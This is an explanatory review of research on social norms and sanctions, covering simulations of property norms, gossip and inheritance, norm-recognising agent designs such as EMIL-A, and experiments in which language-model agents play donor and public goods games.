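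Leibo and colleagues use "convention" differently from Lewis, who required each person to prefer conforming as long as the others did. Their theory doesn't use preferences or payoffs. It models a person as something like a language model, choosing what to do by completing a text that includes the present situation and relevant memories. The completion roughly answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A memory of someone scolding a stranger for an act makes that act a less likely continuation, while memories of many people doing it without comment make it more likely.

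On this view, people punish because they have seen others punish in similar cases, and they need not expect to gain by it. That would explain why they sometimes punish at a loss to themselves, but it does not show that the loss makes no difference. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour and argue that their theory can explain this too, as something people have learned. They consider their theory simpler than theories based on payoffs, because a modeller does not have to invent numbers for what each person wants. This is debatable, since the modeller has to supply a network trained on a vast amount of human text instead. Two claims that are important for multi-agent systems are conjectures in the paper: that populations will tend to maintain established norms, and that newcomers will adopt them.

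In an older simulation study, *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model*, Andrighetto and Villatoro tested whether telling defectors that they have broken a norm adds anything to the effect of penalising them. They had 100 agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. In some runs, agents could only penalise defectors. In others, agents that recognised a norm of cooperation also told defectors that they had broken it.

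By the calculation above, a penalty of 3 should be enough, but in the simulation it produced cooperation only when it came with the message and at least 70 agents held the norm from the start. A penalty of 5 produced cooperation with or without the message, but the total cost of enforcement was about 17% lower with it. When Andrighetto and Villatoro switched off all penalties after 600 steps, agents that had received the messages kept cooperating longer.

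These results depend heavily on the agents' design. Each agent tracked how important the norm seemed, and this measure influenced whether it cooperated. A penalty with a message raised the measure three times as much as a penalty alone. The simulation therefore shows what follows if messages have a strong effect, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Twelve agents and a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop norms of helping those who help others. In each run, 12 copies of one model each started with 10 units of a resource. Every round, the experimenters paired them at random, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount given. The agents swapped roles for the next round. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could not expect its partner to repay it.

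The donor saw the share of resources that the recipient had given away in the previous round, the share that the recipient's partner had given away in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The donor could therefore tell whether the recipient had been stingy to a generous agent or to a stingy one.

After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations. The agents were prompted to maximise their own units. If every agent always gave everything, the average at the end of a generation would be 30,720 units.

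Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Average resources rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for GPT-4o, whose agents gave less and less. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed. In the tenth generation, one Claude strategy began by giving 62%, while one GPT-4o strategy began at 6%. The Claude strategy based later gifts mainly on what the recipient had last given, and gave less to anyone who had given under 24%.

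Even Claude succeeded in only three runs out of five. In those runs, the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold, as one would expect in a game with two stable outcomes. Five runs are too few to establish whether there is a threshold or where it is.

They then let donors punish by spending any number of units to take away twice as many from the recipient. The effect differed between models.

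| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

Gemini's agents punished so often that they destroyed much of what they had. Claude's result is harder to interpret. With six encounters per round, 0.06% comes to a handful of punishments over all five runs, far too few to have deterred anyone directly. The possibility of punishment may have been enough, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. The difference may also have been partly luck, because Claude's results varied so much from run to run.

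The agents could already punish without giving up any resources, by giving nothing. When Vallinder and Hughes limited the history donors saw to the recipient's last gift, cooperation increased less among the Claude agents. This may be because donors had less information for distinguishing justified refusals from selfish ones, but they also had less information about how generous the population was in general.

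### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of only one group could then spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. Each of these tokens either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

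If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, one that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens keeps those 20 and loses only 4.6 from its share of the pool, a gain of about 15.4. The other six can cancel this gain by each spending one token on punishment, which takes 18 from the free rider. Offsetting the gain with rewards would take 16 tokens, but rewards only move tokens between members, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target.

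Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and with 40 if nobody contributes. The figures in the table are averages over all rounds, except the 93% for people, which comes from the final rounds of an earlier experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

| Players | Contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Penalties per reward | Payoff per round |
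|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
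| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the others. Agents running o1-mini often explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff, and about 69% of their contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

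That conclusion fits the comparison between types of model better than the comparison within o3-mini, where contributions rose with the amount of reasoning but payoffs fell. At high effort, o3-mini's agents averaged 37 tokens, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, because punishment destroyed more tokens than contributions added. The figures for high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

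People and Llama-3.3-70B reached almost the same level of contributions, but people punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. The older models' high contributions are therefore not good evidence that penalties made them contribute. These models may contribute readily whether or not anyone can punish them, and the same readiness could lead them to choose the sanctioning group.

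The prompt did not instruct the agents to maximise their payoffs, but Anagnou and Salge point out that it called the situation a public goods game, which a language model would probably recognise from its training text.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played a public goods game with and without the option to punish. This option raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it did not increase cooperation among the agents at any model size. Being punished in one round also did not make an agent noticeably more or less likely to punish in the next.

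Agents that make poor use of peer punishment can still cooperate if a third party enforces the terms. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. The mediator worked better than either costly sanctions between the agents or a court that checked complaints against a public record of transactions.

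## Who pays for a property norm in a foraging simulation

In 1995, Conte and Castelfranchi complained that AI researchers treated norms only as aids to coordination. The same year, they published a simulation to see whether a norm could control aggression and what would happen to the agents that followed it. The agents compete for food, and the norm forbids them to attack an agent that is eating its own food. Several other researchers later rebuilt the simulation, so its main results come from more than one program.

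Staller and Petta (2001), in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*, set out the rules in detail. Fifty agents move around a grid of 10 by 10 cells whose opposite edges join, with 25 items of food scattered at random. Each agent starts with a strength of 40, and eating an item adds 20. An agent can see the four cells next to it and smell food up to two steps away. On each turn, it does the first thing on this list that it can:

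- eat the food in its cell, which takes two turns
- move towards food that it sees or, failing that, smells
- attack a neighbour that is eating, if its rule allows this
- move at random
- stay where it is

An agent uses 1 unit of strength to move and none to stay where it is. In an attack, the attacker and the victim each lose 4 units, and the attacker gets the food only if it is the stronger of the two. When an agent finishes a food item, a new one appears in a random cell. A match lasts 2,000 turns, and each experiment has 100 matches.

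Conte and Castelfranchi compared three rules for attacking agents that are eating. Blind attackers attack any eater. Strategic attackers attack only eaters that are no stronger than themselves. Norm-followers obey a "finder-keeper" rule, under which food that appears next to an agent belongs to it. They never attack an agent eating its own food, but they may attack one eating food it does not own.

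The table shows the results when all 50 agents followed the same rule. Inequality here is the standard deviation of strength, which measures how far an agent's strength typically is from the average.

| Rule | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Finder-keeper | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

These figures come from a rerun in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998). Staller and Petta note that the figures in the 1995 chapter were much lower, for reasons nobody has explained, but the norm came out best there too.

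The norm helps mainly because each attack uses up 8 units of strength and produces no food. The norm-followers made 6,217 fewer attacks than the blind attackers, which saved about 995 units per agent and accounts for most of the 1,298-unit difference in average strength. Attacks also interrupt meals. Hales (2002) points out in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* that crowded agents can keep snatching an item from one another without anyone eating it. Strategic attackers end up the most unequal because strong agents are rarely attacked, so they keep their food and become stronger.

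### Cheaters among norm-followers

The result changed when 25 agents followed one rule and 25 followed another.

| Population | Average strength of each group |
|---|---|
| Blind and strategic | blind 4,142, strategic 4,890 |
| Blind and finder-keeper | blind 5,221, finder-keeper 4,124 |
| Strategic and finder-keeper | strategic 5,897, finder-keeper 2,634 |

Norm-followers did worse than whichever group they shared the grid with. They did not disturb other agents that were eating, but those agents took food from them.

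The mark of ownership indicates which of two agents should give way, as priority to the right does at a crossroads. But a fight is much less of a deterrent than a crash. An attack subtracts 4 and a meal adds 20, so an attacker gains on average if it gets to finish the meal more than one time in five. A strategic attacker also avoids the fights it is sure to lose, and knowing who owns the food gives it no reason to hold back.

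The average strengths of strategic attackers and norm-followers fall in the same order as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Cheaters in the mixed population average 5,897, agents in a population where everyone keeps the norm average 5,585, agents in one where nobody keeps it average 4,727, and norm-followers in the mixed population average 2,634. The parallel is not exact, because the mixed population contained 25 cheaters rather than one. But one agent's switch would hardly change that population, so a norm-follower in it could expect to roughly double its strength by starting to cheat.

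Partial compliance also left the population as a whole worse off than no compliance. The mixed population averaged 4,266, compared with 4,727 when nobody followed the norm, and it had more attacks. Restraint by only some agents therefore produced none of the benefit that came from full compliance.

### Remembering and reporting cheaters

Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci tried to shift this burden onto the cheaters. In their first version, a norm-follower remembered any agent that attacked it while it was eating its own food. From then on, it treated that agent the way a strategic attacker would, and respected only the property of the others. In the second version, norm-followers also shared their lists of cheaters when they met, unless either had the other on its list.

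| What norm-followers do | Cheaters' average | Norm-followers' average | Average of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect all owners | 5,897 | 2,634 | 4,266 |
| Stop respecting known cheaters | 5,973 | 3,764 | 4,869 |
| Also share their lists | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,851 |

Memory alone did not hurt the cheaters, because each norm-follower could identify a cheater only after losing food to it. With 25 agents on each side, it would take 625 such losses for every norm-follower to identify every cheater. If norm-followers share what they know, 25 losses, one per cheater, could in principle be enough.

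Unlike the costly punishment described in the previous section, this kind of retaliation gives a norm-follower no reason to leave the job to others, because robbing a known cheater uses 4 units for the chance of a meal worth 20. Sharing lists through gossip shifted some of the burden of compliance from norm-followers to cheaters. It lowered the average cheater's total by about 1,000 units and raised the average norm-follower's by nearly as much, but the average across both groups hardly changed.

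Even with gossip, the norm-followers remained slightly behind the cheaters. Castelfranchi and colleagues found that without it, the norm-followers never came close, even on very crowded grids, where they did better than elsewhere.

Hales found a larger gap in a replication where agents acted one at a time in random order. With gossip, cheaters averaged 4,317 and norm-followers 3,880. Half the agents in each mixed population were norm-followers, and the overall average stayed between about 4,000 and 4,150 whatever the norm-followers knew about the cheaters. A population of all strategic attackers averaged 4,134, so making half the agents norm-followers brought no overall gain. Only the population of all norm-followers did clearly better, at 4,451.

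Norm-followers could overtake cheaters if they judged whole groups by the conduct of one member. When Hales put the 25 cheaters in one group and the 25 norm-followers in another, a single theft exposed all the cheaters. With gossip, norm-followers then averaged 4,559 and cheaters 3,730. But when Hales swapped one pair of agents between the groups, cheaters led again, 4,146 to 3,993. Each group now contained at least one cheater, so both soon had a bad reputation, and norm-followers began to rob one another. Inequality among norm-followers rose from 713 to 1,791.

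Hales's agents never lie, and they can never clear a bad reputation. They also share information at no cost, which is a common assumption in models of reputation according to Santos and colleagues' *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*. In that paper's model, where reporting has a cost, only two norms can sustain cooperation, and agents must be able to anticipate whether their opponents will report them. A reporting cost would probably widen the small gap that remained in the 1998 simulation, because the norm-followers would bear that cost.

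### Property and inheritance

Conte and Castelfranchi concluded that the finder-keeper norm reduces inequality as well as aggression. Saam and Harrer suspected that this is true only in societies that start out fairly equal, an argument they trace to Marx. They rebuilt the simulation with agents acting in sequence and got the same ranking of strategies, with average strengths of 4,848 for blind attackers, 5,962 for strategic attackers and 7,405 for norm-followers.

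They then added inheritance. Once every 100 turns, each agent had a chance to reproduce with a neighbour. The two parents pooled their strength, divided it between two children and died. The split was equal in one version and 90% to 10% in the other.

| Rule | Inequality without inheritance | Inequality with equal shares | Inequality with 90/10 shares | Average strength with 90/10 shares | Attacks with 90/10 shares |
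|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1,690 | 202 | 7,662 | 4,852 | 14,059 |
| Strategic | 1,967 | 244 | 9,304 | 5,958 | 5,790 |
| Finder-keeper | 404 | 77 | 11,392 | 7,404 | 1,808 |

With unequal inheritance, the norm still produced the strongest agents and the fewest attacks, but it now also produced the greatest inequality. Saam and Harrer concluded that the same norm can reduce inequality in one society and increase it in another.

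This is true of the absolute gaps between agents, but the standard deviation tends to grow with the average. Under 90/10 inheritance, the standard deviation divided by average strength is 1.58 for blind attackers, 1.56 for strategic attackers and 1.54 for norm-followers. Without inheritance, the ratios are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.05. The evidence that unequal inheritance cancels the norm's equalising effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses it.

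The same caution applies to another extension, in which food that appeared on an agent's cell was worth more if the agent was strong. Norm-followers were still the most equal when this advantage was small. When it was large, they were less equal than blind attackers (inequality of 7,879 compared with 7,651), but their average strength was also much higher (9,096 compared with 6,655).

Saam and Harrer connect these results with Ullmann-Margalit's norms of partiality, which protect the position of those who are already well off. A ban on taking other people's property can do this without mentioning rich or poor, because those who own more have more to protect. But the simulation is an imperfect example, because the norm protects only food, and no agent can seize another's accumulated strength under any of the three rules. Without the norm, moreover, it is mostly the strong who rob the weak.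 The heirs owe their advantage to the inheritance rule, which is the same in all three populations.

Staller and Petta's simulation fits the idea better, although they designed it to study emotions. Their agents weighed hunger against a concern for the norm, so weak agents robbed owners and stopped once they were strong enough. When agents obeyed the norm from the start, inequality was 418. When they obeyed only after reaching a strength of 1,000, it was 1,413, not far below the 1,722 of agents that never obeyed, even though attacks fell by almost two-thirds. Staller and Petta explain that the norm applies equally to strong and weak agents, so it does little to reverse differences that arise before agents begin to obey it. A property norm adopted after agents have fought over resources can therefore preserve much of the resulting inequality.

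### Why a higher average can leave some agents worse off

Among Saam and Harrer's populations that followed a single rule, the finder-keeper norm gave the highest average strength. A higher average is not necessarily a Pareto improvement, since some agents may still be worse off. Suppose one agent has a strength of 8,000 under blind aggression and would have 14,000 under the norm, while another has 1,700 and would have 800. Their average rises from 4,850 to 7,400, but the weaker agent loses more than half its strength.

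Saam and Harrer's figures do not show whether anything like this happened. The ratios of inequality to average strength are nearly constant, but they would also be nearly constant if the norm had made every agent about 50% stronger, in which case nobody would have lost.

If the 25 strategic attackers in the original simulation's mixed population started to follow the norm, average strength would rise from 4,266 to 5,585. On average, each agent that already followed it would gain 2,951, but each former attacker would lose 312. The attackers therefore have reason to resist a change that would benefit the population as a whole, unless the others compensate them or reduce the gains from breaking the norm.

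### A norm that the cheaters cannot break

Saam and Harrer also questioned whether the cheaters break a norm. Conte and Castelfranchi, following Hart, held that norms are imposed obligations. But in the simulation, the finder-keeper rule is built into the norm-followers' program, and nobody imposes it on the cheaters. On this reading, the cheaters cannot violate it, and the norm-followers' retaliation is not a sanction. Saam and Harrer suggested that the norm-followers are the ones who violate the norm when they rob known cheaters.

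That last point depends on what the norm requires. If agents must respect every owner, retaliation breaks the norm, but if they must respect only owners who respect others, retaliation is allowed. Either way, the figures for who gains and who loses are the same. The criticism is a more serious problem for the simulation as a model of prescriptions. The norm-followers do not deliberate about whether to rob an owner, because their program rules out the attack, much as a social law would. Conte and Castelfranchi gave the norm a new function but kept the mechanism used in the research they were criticising.

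Saam and Harrer's alternative imposes the norm on everyone. It draws on the sociologist Haferkamp, who argued that groups with more resources get norms that suit them by transferring some of those resources to poorer groups, and become more powerful by punishing deviance. About half the agents belong to an in-group that keeps the norm and starts with twice the strength of the outsiders. The model works as follows:

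- Each in-group agent pays 1 unit per turn into a fund, which is shared equally among all the agents.
- An in-group agent that sees an outsider attack another agent nearby spends 4 units to take 6 from the attacker, and gains 1 point of power.
- Each point of power adds 1 unit to the value of food that appears on the agent's cell.

Norm-followers averaged slightly more than blind attackers (3,717 compared with 3,437) but far less than strategic attackers (2,086 compared with 6,195). The fund explains much of the gap with strategic attackers. A norm-follower contributes 1 unit per turn and gets back about half a unit, while an outsider gets half a unit without contributing. Over 2,000 turns, each norm-follower therefore loses about 1,000 units and each outsider gains the same amount.

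The penalty was also too small. By the end of a match against strategic attackers, norm-followers had an average power of 118, so food appearing on their cells was worth about 138, and a penalty of 6 did little to deter theft. The norm-followers even made slightly more attacks than the outsiders, because they tried to recover what they had lost. Saam and Harrer acknowledge that the model is seriously flawed because the in-group's power keeps growing and is never used up.

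### When the norm has to spread

In all these simulations, the norm-followers follow their rule no matter how much they lose by it. Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, let a property norm spread or die out. Their agents collected sugar on a larger grid. Agents with the norm marked plots as their own and left other agents' plots alone. Children inherited the norm from their parents, and agents could also gain or lose it through their neighbours.

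When no agent had the norm, populations survived only if agents needed very little sugar. When all agents had it, populations survived much more often, because sugar had time to grow back on the marked plots. But when only half had it at the start, the norm disappeared in all but two runs. Agents without it collected more sugar in the short term and had more children, even in populations that later starved because the norm was gone.

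Punishment could keep the norm from disappearing if the punisher lost nothing by it. When each act of punishment took 12 units from the violator and 4 from the punisher, the tendency to punish declined from the beginning, and the norm could then disappear as well. Flentge and colleagues attribute this to agents that kept the norm but left the punishing to others.

The norm also had a drawback when food was plentiful. Where agents needed the least sugar, the grid could support about 150 fewer of them with the norm than without it, because owners left sugar uncollected on plots they could not see.

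A later simulation suggests that agents may not need to bear the burden of punishment indefinitely. In *Normative feeling* (2024), agents competing for a shared resource evolved to consume more when in a bad mood, and the population collapsed. With punishment, they evolved to consume less in a bad mood. Once punishment had established this response, mood could act as a signal to hold back without physical enforcement.

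## How an agent comes to treat a command as an obligation

In Conte and Castelfranchi's theory of norms, agents decide whether to follow a rule, unlike the norm-followers in the foraging simulation. Such an agent recognises a rule as a command that applies to it and believes it ought to obey, but can still refuse. In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) argues that a rule counts as a norm only if agents can break it. This would exclude any social law that a designer builds into the robots.

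### From hearing a rule to following it

Take the rule "One must answer when asked", an example that Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013) use in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*. According to the theory, an agent that follows this rule goes through these steps:

1. It hears someone say "You must answer when asked", or sees others answering.
2. It forms a normative belief, a belief that certain agents must, must not or may do something in a certain situation. Here it believes that anyone who hears a question must answer.
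3. It works out whether it is one of the agents to whom the rule applies.
4. It decides whether to adopt a normative goal, a goal it holds only because of the normative belief. If it learned that the rule had lapsed, it would drop the goal of answering.
5. It weighs this goal against its other goals and decides whether to obey.
6. It answers.

The process can stop at any step. The agent may think the rule applies only to employees, have a secret to keep, or not know the answer. It may also face a conflicting rule, as when someone in a theatre asks a question during the play. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, suggest higher-level rules for such conflicts, such as giving priority to the newer or the least restrictive norm. An observer would see the same silence in all these cases, but the remedies differ. Repeating the rule may help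 an agent that has not recognised it, but will do little for one that is keeping a secret.

Castelfranchi explains that the rule applies to a whole class of agents, so an agent that adopts it also adopts the goal that everyone in the class should answer. The agent repeats the rule to others and watches whether they comply. When they don't, it is disappointed as well as surprised.

People rarely reason through all these steps. Most drivers stop at a red light out of habit. But if an ambulance comes up behind them with its siren on, they may remember the rule and decide it is better to break it. Castelfranchi treats the habit as a shortcut that the driver can abandon when they need to think. A driver with only the habit, and no belief about a rule, would have nothing to weigh against the ambulance's need to pass.

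### Goals that come from someone else

Castelfranchi objects to theories in which all of an agent's goals start as its own desires and norms only block some ways of pursuing them. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver parcels. Removing some of its possible actions may change its route, but everything it does will still serve that goal. If it adopts a rule that it must answer questions, it will stop when a stranger asks for directions, although this does nothing for its deliveries.

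An agent adopts another's goal when it comes to have that goal because it believes the other has it. It may do so out of kindness, for payment or because the two are working towards the same end. To make a living, for example, a baker adopts customers' goal of having bread. In Castelfranchi's ideal case, obeying a norm requires the agent to adopt the goal specifically because an authority wants it to and because it recognises that authority.

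An agent's reason for acting matters even when the action is the same. Suppose a pregnant woman on a bus believes she has a right to another passenger's seat. The passenger may get up out of pity, out of fear, for two dollars, or because the bus has reached their stop. She gets the seat in each case, but the passenger has not acknowledged her right. She owes gratitude to a passenger who acted out of pity, but owes nothing for a seat she had a right to. Next time, a passenger who gave up the seat for money may stay seated if nobody pays, while one who accepts her right will need neither payment nor supervision to get up.

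A game theorist could treat an obligation as just another payoff. Bicchieri's k, which measures how much a player minds breaches of a norm, can describe an agent that has already adopted the norm. But the formula takes k as given, so it doesn't explain how hearing a command could raise k from zero. Castelfranchi's theory is an attempt to explain that change.

The agent doesn't need to know what the rule is for. A mother tells her child to brush their teeth because she wants to prevent decay, but the child does it to obey her and make her happy. Castelfranchi thinks governments often treat citizens this way, and that this is partly unavoidable because nobody can understand the purpose of every rule. But people who obey without understanding cannot tell whether a rule serves the common good or only those who made it.

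### Three ways to build a norm into an agent

In 1995, Conte and Castelfranchi compared recognised obligations with two simpler designs. The table follows Saam and Harrer's summary of that comparison.

| | Fixed constraint | Ordinary goal | Recognised obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The agent lacks the forbidden actions | The norm is one goal among others | The agent believes it ought to act, and may form a goal to do so |
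| Reliability | High | Low, because more urgent goals can displace it | Medium, because dropping it costs the agent more than dropping an ordinary goal |
| Learning | None while the system runs | Limited, because the designer should add goals offline | The agent can acquire new norms while the system runs |
| Can express "do" as well as "do not" | No | Yes | Yes |
| If the agent's way of complying fails | It cannot change the constraint | It can try another way | It can try another way |
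| Social control | Unnecessary | None | Agents have an interest in monitoring one another |

The last entry for obligations reflects what agents give up by obeying. An agent that gives something up has reason to check that others do too.

The "No" for fixed constraints is too strong, since Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law requires robots to keep moving. But an obligation can also cover a duty with no set time, such as returning a borrowed tool, which is hard to express as a constraint.

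Recognised obligations are more useful when new rules appear while the system is running, or when agents have to deal with exceptions. They are less suitable when a single violation would cause a collision and the rule will never change, because high reliability then matters more than the ability to learn. Conte and Castelfranchi expected agents that represent norms to perform better than agents that merely conform, but in 1995 they admitted that they were "far from being able to execute such a test". The table therefore contains only their inferences from the designs and no measurements.

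### When "everyone does this" becomes "one must do this"

Suppose all the robots in a building keep right because this prevents collisions. A new robot can infer from watching them that keeping right is in its interest. According to Conte and Castelfranchi, keeping right becomes a prescription for the new robot when it believes that the others require it to keep right, and stops being one if it loses that belief. Watching more robots makes the new robot more confident that they all keep right, but it can be certain of this without believing that it must do the same.

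No authority has to issue the command. A norm can spread without anyone deciding to create it if enough agents believe that the group requires something of them and pass this belief on. In *The Mental Path of Norms*, Conte and Castelfranchi (2006) try to unite conventions and prescriptions through the idea of an impersonal command. Castelfranchi illustrates the difference between personal and impersonal commands with a mother who first says "I don't want you to say dirty words" and later says "One should not say dirty words". The first sentence expresses her own wish, while the second presents a rule that applies to everybody, including children whose mothers don't object to such words.

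People may start to make such demands because they rely on a regularity. Castelfranchi argues that someone who relies on others to keep right predicts that they will and also wants them to. Verbeek similarly explains why so few conventions remain mere conventions. Once people have reason to expect conformity from one another, they tend to resent anyone who knowingly harms them by deviating. A driver who takes someone else's parking space can therefore offer the excuse that they didn't know whose it was. The excuse would be pointless if the owner had only predicted wrongly.

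Both accounts start with expectations. Conte and Castelfranchi add a belief that a command is in force, while Verbeek adds resentment and the motives that make it seem justified.

### A program that recognises norms

The EMIL project, funded by the European Commission, set out to build agents that could come to treat a command as an obligation. In *Emergence In the Loop*, Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini use "immergence" for the process by which a group's norm enters its members' minds, alongside the more familiar "emergence" of group patterns from individual behaviour. They argue that earlier research had connected conventions with norms only through sanctions. This did not explain how an agent could distinguish a penalty that supports a norm from plain coercion.

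The project's agent design, EMIL-A, has separate modules for recognising a norm, adopting it and complying with it. It also tracks each norm's salience, or how active the norm seems to be in the group. Cecconi and colleagues describe how the recognition module handles different kinds of input:

- "You must answer when asked" and "It is impolite not to answer when asked" each create a candidate belief that one must answer.
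- "When asked, Paul answers" and "Could you answer when asked?" cannot create a candidate, but the agent pays attention to them once it has one. The same is true of seeing someone answer.
- If the share of agents seen to comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and enters long-term memory. If no more support arrives within a set time, the agent forgets the candidate.

A command or a common practice alone is therefore not enough for an EMIL-A agent to recognize an obligation. The agent would not conclude that office workers must arrive at nine just because they all do, and it would ignore a command that nobody followed.

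### Do norm-recognising agents behave differently?

*Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (Campenni, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2013) compared agents of this kind with imitators. Bradford's *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)* rebuilds the simulation and describes its design. Agents move between four settings, each offering two actions unique to it and a third, such as queueing, that is available everywhere. Imitators have no memory and do whatever is most popular in their current setting. Norm-recognisers also exchange messages, and once they recognise a norm for a setting, they follow it whatever the others do.

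In Bradford's version, an agent recognises a norm if enough agents perform the action and the messages about it reach a combined strength above 1. Suppose an agent with a memory of five steps receives a message of strength 0.8. Forgetting reduces this to 0.6 by the next step, when a message of strength 0.7 arrives. The program squares the old strength and adds the new one, which gives 0.36 + 0.7 = 1.06, just above the threshold.

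The main finding was that norm-recognisers were better than imitators at converging on an action. In the original simulation, they converged on the one action available in every setting. Bradford objects that this result seems to depend on such an action existing, and doubts that the action makes sense as a norm for every setting. If people queue everywhere and never do what they were queueing for, the settings no longer differ.

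The comparison also favours the norm-recognisers because they have memory and exchange messages, while the imitators do neither. A fairer test would include imitators that remember what they have seen and exchange messages without treating any of them as commands. In Bradford's version, each message only reports the sender's current action, with a strength chosen at random, so a "must" is just a report with a higher number.

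Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, found that when a barrier suddenly stopped agents from moving between settings, norm-recognisers could develop new norms regardless of which actions were most common. Bradford's thresholds may explain this. They range from 0 to 70%, so an agent with a threshold of 20% can treat a minority's practice as a norm if the messages about it are strong enough.

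Cecconi and colleagues tested norm recognition in a world where agents colour the cells they stand on red, black or grey. Agents may try to match their neighbours or to minimise "interference" with the colours already around them. Red and black interfere with each other by 2 points per cell, while grey interferes with either by 0.75 points. If an agent sees four red cells, three black and two grey, choosing red gives an interference of 7.5, black 9.5 and grey 5.25. Norm-recognisers can also send messages such as "You must use grey", and may follow the most salient norm.

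In 30 runs per condition, worlds without norm-recognisers always ended in a single colour, which could be any of the three. As the share of norm-recognisers grew, more runs ended with two colours, one of which was always grey, and the number of grey cells increased. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that norms in the sense of coordination rules cannot explain this variety, and that norm-recognisers favour the solution that causes less conflict.

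The first conclusion is reasonable, although the result is not very surprising, because the design allows some agents to follow a norm even when it conflicts with what their neighbours are doing. The second needs qualifying because, although grey causes the least interference while the colours are mixed, an entirely red world has none and a world that is partly red and partly grey has some. Cecconi and colleagues acknowledge that grey is better only if there is some other reason to prefer it, and suggest that it might represent a more sustainable way of behaving.

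The agents in this experiment used a simplified EMIL-A in which only the recognition module guided their decisions. The simulation therefore shows what can happen when agents recognise norms, but not how they decide whether to adopt them.

### Whether authority is itself a convention

Verbeek's work suggests a conventionalist reply to Conte and Castelfranchi. A command has no effect unless the agent treats its source as an authority, and the agent may do this because it expects everyone else to do the same.

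Verbeek begins with the problem that a norm seems to make no difference to what a rational agent does. Obeying is irrational if the norm requires anything other than the agent's best option, and the agent would have chosen the best option anyway. Verbeek answers that in some situations no option is best until a norm exists. At the crossroads described earlier, for example, the drivers' only reason to give priority to the right is what they expect of one another.

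Verbeek extends this to law. In a well-ordered society, people expect one another to conform to the law, whatever it says, and this gives the legislature's words their authority. When Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right, the new law was enough to change what drivers expected of one another. On the first morning, nobody could have seen other drivers complying, but drivers could switch at once because they expected each other to obey the legislature. An EMIL-A agent that had to observe compliance first would have recognised the norm too late.

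This explains well why agents obey one source and not another, but it works less well when an agent would gain by disobeying. Suppose the robots in a warehouse can take orders from either of two dispatchers, and each robot gains 1 a day if they all follow the same one. Once they have settled on a dispatcher, no robot gains by switching to the other. Then the dispatcher tells one robot to give up its place at a charging point, which would lower its payoff by 2. If the robot can ignore this order unnoticed and still follow the dispatcher's other orders, it gains 2 by disobeying, however firmly everyone expects obedience. If the other robots would notice and refuse to work with it for three days, it would lose 3 by disobeying and so do better to obey, but then the threat of a sanction explains its obedience.

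Verbeek accepts that mere conventions give people reasons only if they have the right interests. To explain why people follow other norms when doing so is not in their interest, Verbeek adds trustworthiness and fairness, which lead people not to let down those who rely on them. Expectations are still necessary, because a trustworthy person needs to know what others are relying on. But expectations alone no longer explain obedience, because the agent must already have these motives.

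The two theories disagree most clearly when nobody is relying on the agent. If a driver reaches a red light on an empty road at night, stopping protects no one, so in Verbeek's theory trustworthiness gives the driver little reason to stop. In Castelfranchi's theory, the duty remains because it comes from the authority behind the rule. Verbeek also thinks that a norm has no authority over someone who could never benefit from complying, since others would know this and would not rely on them. Castelfranchi holds that people can refuse to comply with a norm but cannot cancel the duty by refusing.

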